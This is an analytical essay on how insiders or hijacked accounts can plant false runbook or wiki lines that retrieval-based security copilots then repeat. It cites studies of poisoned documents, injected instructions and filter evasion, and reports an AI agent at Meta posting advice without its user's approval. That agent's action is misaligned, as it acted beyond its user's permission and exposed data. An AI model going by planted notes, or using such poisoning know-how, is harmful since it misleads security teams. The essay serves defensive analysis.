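# Insiders and compromised administrators as authors of misleading operational notes

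## Operational notes, the assistants that read them and the people who write them

Organizations that run large computer systems keep *operational notes*, which are internal texts that staff or software assistants use to interpret or handle system events. They include *runbooks*, which are written procedures for recurring tasks or alerts; wiki pages on how a system normally behaves; and tickets, in which staff record what happened, what they did and why they closed the case. A note can mislead because its author was careless, because the system changed afterwards, or because its author wanted it to mislead. Deliberately misleading notes are hardest to deal with when the author was authorized to edit the page.

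The most important readers work in a *security operations center* (SOC), the team that watches alerts and starts the response to incidents. An alert is an automatic message that some activity has matched a detection rule, which is rarely enough to show whether the activity is an attack. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), a study of SOC practitioners, describes how analysts compare alerts with information about the machines involved, past events and outside intelligence, and how responders follow playbooks (much the same thing as runbooks) with steps for particular scenarios. *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (2026) describes one company's runbook page, which contains a description of the alarm, a summary of how to verify and resolve it, steps for the operator, and an annotated history of related tickets. The instructions on such a page are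 reliable only if its factual claims are correct.

Tarn Logistics, a fictional company, copies its servers' data to storage every night. The copying program signs in through a service account, which is an account for software rather than for a person. A detection rule fires whenever that account reads a large number of files. According to the runbook, night-time alerts on the backup account are expected and analysts may close them. That line would read the same whether it was true, outdated (perhaps because the backups moved to midday last spring and nobody updated the page), or planted so that the SOC would ignore the account at night.

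### Who can change a note

*Write access*, the permission to create or change operational notes, is usually broad. *TriFleetRCA* (Patel, Mohanty and Chaudhary, 2026) presents an assistant that diagnoses faults in server clusters, and starts from the observation that many people can edit the runbooks the assistant reads. Someone can add text by writing a wiki page, getting a change accepted into a shared repository, or filing a ticket that the indexing software picks up automatically.

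Under the default settings of Confluence, a widely used company wiki, an employee who can write up her own procedure can usually rewrite a colleague's. Pages are open to viewing or editing unless someone restricts them, according to Atlassian's *Confluence permissions structure*. Confluence groups pages into "spaces", often one per team. In an older edition, covered by Atlassian's *Space Permissions Overview*, permission to add pages includes permission to edit existing ones. In the newer scheme, described in Atlassian's *What are Confluence's roles?*, Collaborators can add and edit content in the space, and only the Viewer role, among the four defaults, is limited to viewing and commenting.

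Broad write access helps keep notes current. Notes go stale, and the person who discovers it is whoever follows the procedure and finds that it no longer works. If that person has to file a request and wait, the page stays wrong for longer. Restricting write access therefore keeps out honest editors who would fix a note as well as dishonest ones. *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* describes a system that goes further in making notes easy to update. Each time a ticket closes, a software agent looks for gaps in the runbook and drafts suggested edits.

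### From the wiki page to the answer

A *security copilot* is a language-model assistant that helps a SOC triage alerts, investigate and respond. Microsoft, which sells one called Security Copilot, tells customers they can connect it to their own wikis, investigation and response procedures and historical data. It gives the example of an analyst asking which steps to follow after a user's repeated failed sign-ins. Microsoft also advises teams using another product, an operations agent, to upload their runbooks so that the agent uses their procedures instead of generic advice. One participant in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, whose office had high staff turnover, already had such an assistant in production for training new employees, who are the readers least able to notice that a note is wrong.

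These assistants rely on *retrieval*, which means they search stored documents and put the best matches into the model's input before answering. This process has four steps.

Before anyone asks a question, indexing software cuts each document into chunks, and an embedding model turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers (1,536 in *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation*). Chunks with similar meanings get vectors that lie close together.

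Searching starts when the analyst types. The software turns the question into a vector $q$ by the same method and scores every chunk vector $d$ by its closeness, commonly with the cosine of the angle between the two:

$$\text{sim}(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}$$

Both inputs to the formula come from text, so it doesn't account for who wrote the chunk or whether the chunk is true. In *TriShieldRAG*, Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026) describe this weakness, explaining that a retriever returns any document that resembles the query, whether or not the document is true. Some products, including Security Copilot's search plugin, add keyword matching, which also depends only on the words.

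In the next step, insertion, the software pastes the top chunks (five, in the runbook system above) into the prompt, together with the question and the model's standing instructions. In *ConfusedPilot*, an early security study of such systems, RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues (2024) trace several of the weaknesses they found to this step, because instructions and retrieved text reach the model as a single string with no obvious boundary between them. They add that a flat ban on obeying retrieved text would make the system less useful, since some documents contain instructions that the user wants the model to follow. This is the normal case with runbooks, which are written to be followed.

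The runbook system's prompt makes the model consult the runbook before anything else, and the system posts its first comment on a ticket after a median of 36 seconds. At Tarn, an alert on the backup account at two in the morning would bring up the line about night-time alerts, and the assistant would probably recommend closing the ticket before anyone had formed a view of it.

Assistants of this kind often search past tickets too, so several tickets closed because of the same runbook line can look like independent evidence that the alert is harmless. RoyChowdhury and colleagues describe the same loop in general office work, in which an employee saves an assistant's false answer in a new document and the assistant later retrieves that document. By then, the attacker may have deleted the original.

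### Where the author's name goes

The wiki's page history, the repository's change log and the ticket's audit trail all record a note's *provenance*, meaning which account wrote it, when and through which system. Much of that information can be lost when the note is indexed. To connect a search index to Security Copilot, an administrator fills in a setup form, documented by Microsoft, that specifies which fields hold the vector, the text and the title. The form has no entry for an author. Security Copilot's answers then show document titles without links. To find out who wrote the Tarn line, an analyst has to find the page by its title and search its history for the edit that added the line.

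This is a design choice, and products differ. In the 2024 tests, Copilot for Microsoft 365, Microsoft's general office assistant, named a document's author and linked to the file. Microsoft's systems also preserve the reader's identity throughout the process. The assistant retrieves only documents that the person asking may open, and in 2025 Microsoft announced a preview feature that brings document-level permissions into its search service's index. So engineers can keep information about people attached to a document on its way to the model, but they have done so mainly for confidentiality, to control who may read it.

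Security Copilot also accepts direct file uploads, but according to Microsoft's *Add a source by uploading a file (Preview)*, only the account that uploaded a file can use it. A false upload would therefore mislead only its own author. The risk comes from shared sources, namely the wiki, the repository and the ticket archive behind a common index.

### The people behind the account

An *insider* is a current or former employee, contractor or partner who has or had authorized access and misuses it. A *hijacked account* is a legitimate account that someone other than its owner controls, for instance after stealing a password. Insiders and hijackers differ mainly in what they know about the company and how long they can wait. Their edits look alike in the page history because the wiki records only the account used.

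Suppose the history at Tarn shows that the line came from a senior backup engineer's account on a Tuesday afternoon. The engineer could have been right, mistaken or dishonest, or could have been on holiday while someone else used the account. Putting the author's name back into the assistant's prompt would help an investigator later, but it would not distinguish these cases, and neither would a score for the author's past reliability.

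### False statements and hidden instructions

Much of the security work on malicious documents concerns indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions to the model in a document to change what it does. Mohanty and colleagues distinguish this from the corruption of facts, in which a document contains a false statement and the model repeats it. If somebody planted the Tarn line, it is a false statement of fact. It is written for ordinary readers in plain English, and a human analyst who opened the page would see nothing odd.

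That difference determines which filters can work. The guard in TriFleetRCA checks each runbook for a small set of patterns typical of injected instructions, and a plain sentence about backup schedules contains none of them. Another common filter measures perplexity, roughly how surprising a text is to a language model, on the theory that planted text reads strangely. Mohanty and colleagues report that in PoisonedRAG, an earlier attack study, this filter scored 0.25 and 0.12 on two question sets, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection. The false passages, written by a language model, looked more natural than the genuine ones. False notes written by a fluent employee should evade the filter at least as well.

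In some experiments, planted documents failed to mislead the assistant. RoyChowdhury and colleagues first tried a false document with no instructions in it. In their invented company, a saleswoman uploaded a fake sales report that contradicted her manager's real one. Copilot presented both reports, with their authors and links, and the researchers counted the attempt as a failure because a director who saw both would become suspicious. Copilot omitted the real report only after they added text directed at the assistant. In the TriFleetRCA experiments, Patel and colleagues planted a runbook with an instruction to delete a namespace, a whole section of the cluster. With the guard switched off, the model recommended the deletion in 0 of 20 analyses. The researchers attribute this to the model's concrete evidence of the real fault, which contradicted the instruction.

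Both results depend on a visible contradiction, and the Tarn case has none. The saleswoman could only add a rival report next to the real one, whereas an author with ordinary wiki rights can change the one page that everybody uses. The deletion order contradicted the logs, but the backup line is consistent with them because it is a claim about how to read them. The account did read many files at night, as the note would lead an analyst to expect. Twenty runs with a single planted document are also few. Even if the runs were independent, zero out of 20 would be compatible with a true rate of about 16 percent. So these experiments give some reassurance about crude or easily contradicted notes, but very little about a plausible note on how to interpret the evidence.

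A false fact can also do more damage here than in an ordinary question-answering system. *Poisoned Playbooks* (2026), which examines tampered write-ups in public-style security repositories, points out that security agents use retrieved knowledge as operational guidance, so a bad entry changes what the agent does as well as what it writes.

### The threat model

A threat model states what the attacker can do and what lies outside the analysis. Here it has four conditions:

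- The author has signed in with valid credentials.
- The system permits the edit.
- The text is fluent and on topic.
- Only its content is wrong.

The first two get the author past the login controls and permission settings. The third gets the text past filters for strange wording and helps it rank well in search. Neither the login system nor the search index records whether the text is true. The author does not tamper with the model, the machine it runs on or the prompt, and hides no instructions in the text. RoyChowdhury and colleagues and Patel and colleagues also assume an attacker who works only through documents, but they include text written to steer the model, so the threat model here is stricter.

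The assistant works as designed under these conditions. *SHIELDA* (2025), a framework for handling failures in AI agents, puts faulty, outdated and adversarial knowledge base entries into a single category because any of them can mislead a working agent. That grouping makes sense for an engineer who has to repair the output, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether Tarn has a documentation problem or an intruder.

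### What vendors say about insiders

RoyChowdhury and colleagues complained in 2024 that companies selling retrieval assistants concentrated on attacks from outside the enterprise rather than from insiders. They cited Microsoft, whose documentation emphasized protecting company data from vendors, governments and other outside parties. They also found little analysis of whether an insider could use such a system to corrupt information without being detected.

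Microsoft's more recent pages partly address the risk of insiders planting misleading notes. The security page for Microsoft 365 Copilot covers who may read what and describes classifiers that detect and block injected instructions. Microsoft also warns that responses may be inaccurate and tells users to apply human judgment. It says its Defender product can flag an internal SharePoint file that carries hidden instructions, which would catch some insiders, but only those who write instructions to the model. Microsoft's *Protect your organization's use of AI apps and data* discusses insider risk by name, in terms of data oversharing, sensitive data use and risky user behavior. A 2026 Microsoft deployment guide comes a little closer by mentioning out-of-date or irrelevant responses, though a stale page is a different problem from one planted to mislead.

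The clear exception is Microsoft's *AI Application Security Series 1*, an undated guide for organizations adopting AI tools. It warns that employees with legitimate access can misuse these systems, and one of its scenarios is a rogue insider who uploads a fake incident response playbook. The 2024 complaint therefore no longer holds without qualification, at least for Microsoft, the vendor it singled out.

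The remedies in that scenario still work better against an intruder than against a trusted editor. The guide recommends validating and signing sources, limiting write access, watching for unusual updates to the knowledge base, and planting a canary document, a decoy that raises an alarm when someone accesses it. In the scenario, the canary catches the insider. At Tarn, whoever was using the backup engineer's account would have no reason to open a decoy, a signature would confirm that the edit came from the right account, and a one-line change to a page that account maintains would not look unusual. Limiting write access would help somewhat by reducing the number of accounts that could have planted the line, but the backup engineer's account would still be one of them.

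## How employees and hijacked accounts differ as authors

Tarn's page history shows that the line about night-time alerts came from the backup engineer's account, but not who was using the account. If somebody planted the line, it may have been the engineer, because of a grievance or for an outsider who offered money or made threats. The engineer may be an impostor whom Tarn hired under a stolen identity, or may have left last month with an account that nobody closed. An intruder may also have made the edit without the engineer's knowledge, using a stolen session or after persuading the help desk to reset the password. A newer possibility is an AI agent working with the engineer's permissions.

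All of these authors inherit the account's permissions and name. They differ in how much colleagues already trust the account and in how much they have to add themselves: knowledge of Tarn's systems and people, the house style, and a moment when nobody would question the edit.

### What a sign-in proves

Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Identity Guidelines*, set out the US government's standard for signing in to its systems, and they define authentication narrowly. A successful sign-in establishes that someone controls the secrets that belong to an account. On later visits it gives reasonable assurance that this is the same person as before. Applied to the Tarn edit, the process has four steps:

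1. **Enrollment.** Tarn links a password and a phone app or security key to the engineer's account. The link is only as good as the identity check behind it.
2. **Sign-in.** The user proves control of those items. The standard's middle level of assurance requires two distinct factors, such as a password and a device. The highest level also requires a cryptographic key that nobody can export from the device holding it.
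3. **Session.** Signing in again for every click would be unbearable, so the wiki issues a session secret, usually in a browser cookie. From then on the wiki accepts whoever presents the secret.
4. **Edit.** The wiki saves the new text and enters the account's name in the history.

No step in this sequence checks whether the engineer is at the keyboard when the edit is made, or whether the engineer believes what it says. The standard requires systems to repeat the sign-in periodically in case the user has walked away, which limits how long someone else could use the session but doesn't rule it out. Temoshok and colleagues also acknowledge a larger limit, which is that their protections are meant to prevent the theft of credentials, not to stop a user from handing them over. Very few technical controls can detect or prevent such handovers.

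The routes go wrong at different steps. An impostor gets in at enrollment, when Tarn links a security key to someone other than the person on the contract. A help desk that resets a password for the wrong caller repeats enrollment for an intruder. Someone who steals a session cookie skips the sign-in and takes over an existing session. A former employee still has access if the company failed to undo the enrollment or end the session. A disgruntled or bribed employee passes every step properly, so stronger authentication doesn't stop either.

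### Staff who use their own accounts

A disgruntled employee needs the least preparation to write a misleading note. The employee already knows how colleagues write and which pages they rely on, and can wait for a day when a change to the backup page looks routine.

A bribed employee has the same knowledge but uses it for someone else's plan. Outsiders have bought this kind of help. In May 2025 Coinbase, the largest US cryptocurrency exchange, disclosed that hackers had bribed support staff abroad to steal customer data. Its chief security officer told Fortune (2025) that all the compromised agents worked in India and that the company had fired them immediately. In December its chief executive announced that a former agent had been arrested in India, according to Bloomberg Law's *Coinbase Says Former Agent Arrested In India Over Exchange Hack* (2025).

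The other case involved the security company CrowdStrike, which said it had dismissed an insider who "shared pictures of his computer screen externally" (Paganini, 2025, *CrowdStrike denies breach after insider sent internal screenshots to hackers*). The hackers told reporters that they had agreed to pay him 25,000 dollars for access to CrowdStrike's network, according to Unit 42, the research group of the security firm Palo Alto Networks. Expert Insights' *CrowdStrike Fires Insider After Screenshots Sold To Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters* adds their claim that the money also covered single sign-on cookies, the session secrets that open many company systems at once. CrowdStrike has confirmed only that he shared the pictures, and it denies that anyone breached its systems.

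If the insider did sell his session cookies to the hackers, any edit they then made would have carried his name. It would be unclear whether to call his account "hijacked", since he had sold them the access himself.

In these cases, the buyers are known to have received customer data and pictures of screens. Somebody who photographs a screen for money would presumably change a sentence for money too, but the cases don't show this. The evidence also covers payment, not threats. A coerced employee would have the same permissions and knowledge, but might write less carefully or hope that someone notices.

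### Impostors and leavers

The evidence on false-identity hiring is much better, because US prosecutors have spent years on cases involving North Koreans who take remote IT jobs under other people's names. *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes*, a Justice Department press release from May 2026, describes one case. Companies that thought they had hired "Andrew M.", a real American whose identity the conspirators had stolen, shipped laptops for him to Matthew Knoot's homes in Nashville. Knoot installed remote desktop software on the laptops so that a North Korean worker in China could use them while appearing to work from Nashville. The scheme ran for about a year.

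That case and a separate one against Erick Prince affected nearly 70 US companies, and the sentences in the two cases were the seventh and eighth given to American laptop hosts in five months. In April 2026 the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* described a scheme that used at least 80 stolen identities to get jobs at more than 100 companies. The department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme* covers a man who sold stolen identities to workers who then found jobs at 40 companies. These counts can't safely be added because the companies may overlap. They are counts of deceived employers, and most of the money in these cases was salary. Still, the cases show that someone can pass hiring checks under a false name and receive a real employee's account at many firms.

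An impostor starts with no standing and has to earn it by doing the job. That takes time, but the impostor also learns the house style and local habits. After the impostor has done acceptable work for a year, colleagues trust them for much the same reasons they trust anyone else.

By contrast, a former employee has plenty of knowledge but very little time. In February 2025 a Washington contractor that hosted data for federal agencies fired the twin brothers Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter in an online meeting. According to the Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2026), the company disabled Sohaib's Windows account at about 4:50 p.m., and his attempt to connect five minutes later failed, but Muneeb's connection still worked. Prosecutors allege in the indictment that Muneeb deleted about 96 government databases between 4:56 and 5:52 p.m. A jury convicted Sohaib of conspiracy to commit computer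 fraud, according to the Justice Department's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man* (May 2026).

The contractor revoked one brother's access in time but not the other's, on the same afternoon. Revoking access is difficult partly because ending a session in a company's central sign-in service does not end the sessions already open in other applications, as Temoshok and colleagues note. A departing employee could therefore still edit a wiki page in an open browser after the company had closed the central session. People notice a missing database quickly, but a changed sentence on a wiki page might go unnoticed for months, under the name of someone many readers don't know has left.

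### Intruders who borrow an account

An intruder can take over an employee's account, along with the trust that employee has built up over years, in a few phone calls. *Scattered Spider* (2023), an FBI and CISA advisory that US, Canadian, Australian and British agencies updated in July 2025, describes a criminal group that targets large companies and their contracted help desks. The callers find out what the help desk requires for a password reset, then collect those details about a particular employee. They then pose as that employee and persuade the help desk to reset the password, or to move the second sign-in factor to a device they control. The group also buys stolen credentials and uses malware that collects cookies.

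Following the federal standard would make such calls harder. To recover an account at the middle level of assurance, the user has to repeat the identity check, supply two recovery codes obtained by different methods, or combine one code with a sign-in device already linked to the account. The standard also requires that the account's owner be notified after a recovery. An intruder who gets through has to work before the owner reads that notice or finds that the old password has stopped working. An intruder with a stolen cookie doesn't need a reset, so the owner gets no such notice, although the session will expire. The standard mentions newer methods that tie a session to a key on the user's device, which make a copied cookie less useful.

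### AI agents that write under a person's account

Software can now publish advice that no person decided to publish. In March 2026 an engineer at Meta used an in-house AI agent to analyze a colleague's technical question on an internal forum. The agent posted an answer there without the engineer's approval, according to internal communications and an incident report seen by The Information. The Verge, quoted in Slashdot's *Rogue AI Triggers Serious Security Incident At Meta*, reported that the reply was meant only for the engineer.

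A second employee followed the advice. The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* reports that unauthorized staff could access sensitive company and user data for nearly two hours, and that Meta rated the incident at its second-highest severity level. Meta confirmed the incident to The Information and said no user data was mishandled.

Nobody appears to have intended harm. The incident is relevant because a forum answer that colleagues act on serves as an operational note, and this one had consequences before anyone with authority approved it.

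An agent usually reaches a wiki or forum with an access token, a credential that lets software act on a user's behalf. Temoshok and colleagues forbid services from treating a token alone as a sign that the user is present, since it may remain valid long after the user has left. If the company gives the agent its own account, the agent's posts carry that account's name. If the agent writes through an engineer's account, the page history may show only the engineer's name, and readers couldn't tell from it whether the engineer dictated the edit, approved it or never saw it.

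### The routes side by side

| Author | What the author inherits | What the author must supply | What session signals may show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disgruntled employee | Own permissions and name, with all the standing earned so far | Only the false claim; knowledge and style are already there, and the author picks the moment | Nothing unusual |
| Bribed or coerced employee | The same as the disgruntled employee | Local knowledge and style; the outsider supplies the purpose and perhaps a deadline | Nothing unusual, unless the outsider takes over the session |
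| Person hired under a false identity | The job's permissions and a false name, with little standing at first | Standing, style and local knowledge, all acquired on the job; can wait | Remote-control software on a company laptop; otherwise little |
| Former employee | Whatever access the company failed to revoke, and standing among colleagues who have not heard the news | Knowledge that goes out of date; must act before someone closes the account | Possibly a familiar device and place, but activity after the leaving date |
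| Intruder with a stolen session or reset password | The owner's permissions, name and standing, all at once | Local knowledge and style, learned by reading; must act before the owner or the SOC notices | A new device, place or schedule, or a recent reset |
| AI agent under a person's account | The permissions that the person delegated, and sometimes the person's name and standing | Knowledge and style drawn from the documents it can read; timing follows its task | Machine speed, or activity while the person is away |

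### What device, place and hours reveal

Services can keep checking a session after sign-in. Temoshok and colleagues list signals for this, including usage patterns and timing, typing rhythm, device and browser characteristics, location, and the reputation of the network address. All of them help show whether the current user resembles the account's usual user.

That question suits an intruder on an unfamiliar laptop in another country, though even then the signals are imperfect. According to the FBI and CISA advisory, Scattered Spider consistently uses proxy networks, which disguise where a connection comes from, and rotates machine names. The laptop hosts defeated the location check more thoroughly, since the company's own laptop was at the address on file. Typing rhythm would not have helped much either, because if an impostor has used the account since the first day, the "usual" pattern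 is the impostor's.

With an employee at the usual desk, normal signals are uninformative about honesty. Write $N$ for a session in which everything looks normal, $D$ for a dishonest employee and $H$ for an honest one. Bayes' rule gives the odds between them:

$$\frac{P(D\mid N)}{P(H\mid N)}=\frac{P(N\mid D)}{P(N\mid H)}\times\frac{P(D)}{P(H)}$$

Both employees use their own laptops at their normal hours, so the first fraction on the right is close to 1 and the odds barely change.

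For example, suppose that before checking the session, Tarn gives a 1 percent chance to a dishonest engineer, 1 percent to an intruder and 98 percent to an honest engineer. Suppose also that 95 percent of the engineer's own sessions look normal, whether or not the engineer is honest, and 20 percent of intruders' sessions do. If the session looks normal, the chance of an intruder falls to about 0.2 percent, while the chance of a dishonest engineer stays at about 1 percent. The engineer now accounts for more than four-fifths of the remaining suspicion, and the session check cannot show whether the engineer is honest.

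### How often each route turns up

Few official figures separate these routes, but Australia has some because businesses and federal agencies there must report data breaches that are likely to cause serious harm. Its privacy regulator, the OAIC, received a record 1,205 reports in 2025 and attributed 716 to malicious or criminal activity (*Data breach notifications increase to all time high in 2025*). Of the 405 reports with a malicious or criminal cause in the second half of the year, 253 involved cyber incidents, 88 involved social engineering or impersonation, and 34 involved rogue employees or insider threats, according to IDM's *Data Breach Notifications Hit Record Highs* (2026).

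Insiders were thus behind about 8 percent of the malicious breaches, and impersonation was more than twice as common. That ratio can't be carried over to misleading notes, because the reports cover exposed personal data and would omit a false runbook line that exposed none. They also include only the breaches that somebody noticed and classified, and both an employee who misuses ordinary access and an intruder with a valid cookie are easy to miss. For a company in Tarn's position, the figures are a reason to take account takeover at least as seriously as a malicious employee, but they don't support a more precise estimate.

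### Does an intruder know enough to write a convincing note?

One can reasonably object to treating intruders as serious authors of false notes. An outsider does not know that Tarn's backups run at night, what the team calls the backup account or how its runbooks are worded, and a clumsy edit would attract attention.

An intruder can learn a lot from what a company writes down. Once Scattered Spider has access, it often searches for SharePoint sites, information about backups and instructions for remote access, according to the FBI and CISA advisory. It also searches Slack, Teams and email for discussion of its own intrusion, and its members frequently join the calls where staff organize the response. An intruder who does this learns the house style and what the responders currently believe, which even some employees would not know. According to the advisory, the group does this to avoid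 detection and find new ways in. The advisory is good evidence that intruders can get this knowledge, but it does not describe the group using it to write false notes.

AI tools help with other parts of the problem. Prosecutors allege that the Akhter brothers turned to one for database commands they did not know. Those commands are general technical knowledge, and the brothers already knew their employer's systems. The evidence that AI tools help with prose is indirect and comes from the perplexity tests and automated runbook edits described earlier. A model given the existing pages can probably imitate their format.

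The company's AI assistant may further narrow the gap between what an intruder knows and what an employee knows. An intruder signed in as an analyst could ask it the questions a new recruit would ask and get answers drawn from every document the analyst has permission to open.

The rest of the objection concerns unwritten knowledge and time. Documents seldom record which colleague double-checks everything, or that the backup team has informally agreed to change the schedule next week. A long-serving employee knows such things, and an intruder who misses one may write a line that somebody spots at once. We can't tell from the incidents above how often that would happen. In a proper test, experienced responders would try to pick out edits written by outsiders who had only the company's documents and an AI tool.

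The intruder also has to read existing pages before writing the note. A burst of searches and page views from the backup engineer's account shortly before the edit would give Tarn's investigators a lead. An employee who has maintained the page for years could write the same line from memory.

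## What the CERT case studies show about insiders

An employee who could write a false line from memory may never do so. Since 2004, CERT, a computer security center that the US Defense Department established at Carnegie Mellon University in 1988, has published case studies of what malicious insiders actually did. The studies include figures on who these people were, what access they had and how others found them out. None of the cases below depended on a false runbook line, but a few come close. The figures help show which kinds of author the case studies cover and which they probably miss.

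### Where the evidence comes from

In 2002 CERT and the US Secret Service, which investigates financial and computer crime, began a joint study of about 150 insider incidents. The incidents took place between 1996 and 2002 in American critical infrastructure sectors such as banking, telecommunications, energy and public health. The researchers found the cases by searching news archives, court databases and Secret Service files.

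The most useful of the resulting reports covers sabotage. Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues (2005), in *Insider Threat Study*, examined 49 incidents in which the insider mainly wanted to damage the organization or harm a particular person. They left out cases motivated mainly by money or theft. For each incident, they started with the damage and worked backward to when the insider first thought of it. They read investigative reports, court records and press coverage, and interviewed people at 25 companies and 39 police or prosecutors' offices. They used this material to answer several hundred questions about each case.

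The researchers interviewed only one of the insiders, so their account of motives comes mostly from employers, investigators and court papers, all describing events after the outcome was known. The percentages also need care because each is a share of only the cases for which the researchers had an answer. There were at most 49 such cases, so one case changes a figure by at least two percentage points.

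### Most saboteurs had lost their access

In 92 percent of the cases, a specific event prompted the insider to act, most often dismissal (47 percent), a dispute with a current or former employer (20 percent), or a demotion or transfer (13 percent). Revenge was at least part of the motive in 84 percent. Sixty-two percent of the insiders made plans in advance, and 27 percent of the cases involved technical preparations, such as building and testing a logic bomb, which is hidden code that does damage at a set time or when a particular event occurs.

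When they were hired, 57 percent of these insiders received system administrator access and another 33 percent received some other kind of privileged access. This fits the usual picture of a dangerous insider, such as an author who can rewrite any page on the wiki. When they attacked, however, only 43 percent had authorized access. In 31 percent of the cases the employer had already disabled the insider's access, and in 26 percent the insider had left and the employer had neglected to disable it.

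More than half of the saboteurs, then, had no permission to write anything when they attacked, which makes them more like a former employee or an intruder than a trusted editor. A third used somebody else's username and password, 20 percent used an account they had secretly created, and only 30 percent used their own. One insider set up remote access accounts in the names of his supervisor, the chief financial officer and the vice president of sales without telling them. After the company dismissed him, he signed in through those accounts for two weeks before he attacked. If people like him had edited Tarn's wiki, the page history would often have named an innocent colleague.

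A later report from the same project, *Insider Threat Study* (Kowalski, Cappelli and Moore, 2008), gives higher figures. It covered 52 incidents in information technology and telecommunications. Half of the insiders had authorized access at the time, and 56 percent used their own usernames. Both reports draw on the same pool of cases, so the second is not an independent check on the first. About 31 of the first report's 49 sabotage cases came from this sector, and 30 of the 52 later incidents involved sabotage, so these are probably largely the same cases. The difference more likely comes from the other 22 incidents, which were fraud or theft without sabotage.

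### Fraud is a closer match

By 2006 CERT had sorted 116 cases by type. Cappelli, Moore and Shaw (2006), in *A Risk Mitigation Model*, listed 54 cases of sabotage, 44 of fraud and 40 of theft of intellectual property. These add up to 138, so some cases count under more than one type. The researchers also described what was typical of each type, but gave no percentages for most details.

| | Sabotage | Fraud | Theft of information |
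|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Former employees in highly technical jobs | Current employees in non-technical, non-management jobs | Current employees, over half in technical jobs; almost half had accepted a job elsewhere |
| Why | Revenge | Greed | Money, a sense of entitlement or disgruntlement |
| Which account | Secret, shared or colleagues' accounts, or their own | Their own | Their own, though half also compromised another |
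| Where and when | Remotely, outside working hours | At work, in working hours | At work, in working hours |

The cases in the fraud column are much more like someone quietly writing false notes. Typically, a current employee signed in under their own name, at work, during working hours, and used only legitimate commands. An ordinary runbook edit would look the same, so the session signals discussed earlier would not expose a false one.

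The match is imperfect because these people wanted money, and a false note earns nothing by itself, though it could hide something that does. Cappelli, Caron and colleagues (2008), in *Spotlight On*, describe an IT manager at a state agency who profited from similar concealment. One of the agency's systems notified the security office whenever anyone used a certain function. The manager disabled the single line of code that sent the notice, and could then change information in the system undetected. His fraud ran for more than two years.

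The event still occurred, but the people who should have looked into it did not. The suspicious line in Tarn's runbook would have the same effect. But the manager risked being caught, because anyone who compared the old and new versions of the code could have seen that the notice was gone, and its removal would have been hard to explain. A note's author avoids that risk. At Tarn the alert still fires and the log still records it. The author has changed only what readers think the alert means, and can defend the change as an opinion about normal backups.

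The manager's case is one of 15 in which insiders attacked by programming, out of more than 200 in CERT's database by then. The insider altered programs in 13 of them and critical data in five. According to Cappelli and colleagues, proper controls on changes might have exposed the tampering in all 15 before the code went into use. Some of the organizations logged changes to critical software, but they required no second approval or failed to audit the log.

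One programmer used his boss's computer and username to add two lines of code to his employer's main product. Months after he had left, the code began inserting stray letters into customers' communications. Kowalski and colleagues report that the change log had recorded the release, but nobody had reviewed it. A misleading edit to a wiki can go unnoticed in the same way if nobody checks the page history.

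Another IT manager altered a program that copied passwords between two systems so that it also saved them in readable form. He was the only person on staff who knew the program existed. Many companies have a system that only one employee understands, and that employee usually writes the page about it. A colleague reviewing an edit to that page would have no basis for doubting its content.

### False records and staged rescues

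In the 2005 study, 76 percent of the saboteurs took steps to hide their identity, their actions or both. In the IT and telecommunications cases, they most often did this by deleting or altering records of the incident. An investigator may look into a gap left by a deleted record but accept a plausible false entry.

Keeney and colleagues describe one clear case of a false entry. An insider responded to a network failure, diagnosed the problem and restored service fairly quickly. He also downloaded a logic bomb onto the organization's system and forged a log entry to make it look as if his supervisor had done so. The bomb never went off, but he used it and the entry as evidence that the supervisor had caused the network failure.

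Of the CERT cases described here, this one is closest to a misleading operational note. The person who wrote the false log entry had just fixed the problem, so colleagues had good reason to believe his account of what went wrong. He had also planted the bomb where his entry placed it, so anyone who checked the system would have found it there, which would have seemed to confirm the false account.

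An employee of a large telecommunications company went further and created the emergency himself. Kowalski and colleagues report that he believed he would save the day and impress his new supervisor. One night he used a contractor's badge to enter the company's network operations center, where staff had left all the computers signed in with administrator access. He brought down the system that told emergency operators the address behind an incoming 911 call. He stole the backup tapes, then used the same badge to enter the storage site and steal the copies kept there, taking 55 tapes in all. Most of the affected areas switched to regional 911 systems, but some had no backup. The damage exceeded 200,000 dollars.

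The telecommunications employee apparently wanted to be the person who solved the problem, rather than to get revenge, so he needed a problem that he understood better than anyone else. A similar wish could lead a responder to write false notes. Someone who has secretly caused an alert can supply the explanation for it, and may get credit for a helpful runbook entry. This is speculation. The employee in this case had no authorization to enter either building, and he stole tapes instead of writing anything down.

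The insider's standing played a role in two further cases. A well-respected employee who took pride in his reputation sabotaged his project to hide that he was missing his deadlines. At another company, a network administrator left for a better-paid job but was allowed to keep his email account, which he used to crash the email server he had built. Managers then asked him to help restore the server because he knew the system best, and while doing so he installed a modem that let him back in later. The company estimated the total damage at more than 7 million dollars and went out of business.

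### A model of how sabotage develops

CERT's researchers also tried to explain how an employee becomes a saboteur. *The “Big Picture” of Insider IT Sabotage Across U.S. Critical Infrastructures* (Moore, Cappelli and Trzeciak, 2008) presents a model based on 30 of the 49 cases, chosen because their files held enough information.

The model uses system dynamics, a method that represents a problem as quantities that raise or lower one another. A chain of influences that returns to its starting point forms a loop. A reinforcing loop amplifies a change, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker, while a balancing loop counteracts a change, as a thermostat does. A loop is reinforcing if the number of links in which more of one thing means less of the next is even or zero; otherwise it is balancing.

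In the loop labeled R1, an employee enjoys some freedom at work, such as storing personal files on company machines, and comes to expect it. If managers set few limits, each expectation they satisfy encourages a larger one. How quickly expectations rise also depends partly on the employee's temperament. Then a precipitating event leaves expectations unmet, such as a new supervisor enforcing the rules or somebody else getting the promotion, and the employee becomes disgruntled. The researchers found unmet expectations in every modeled case and inferred from the case histories that lax management had inflated them.

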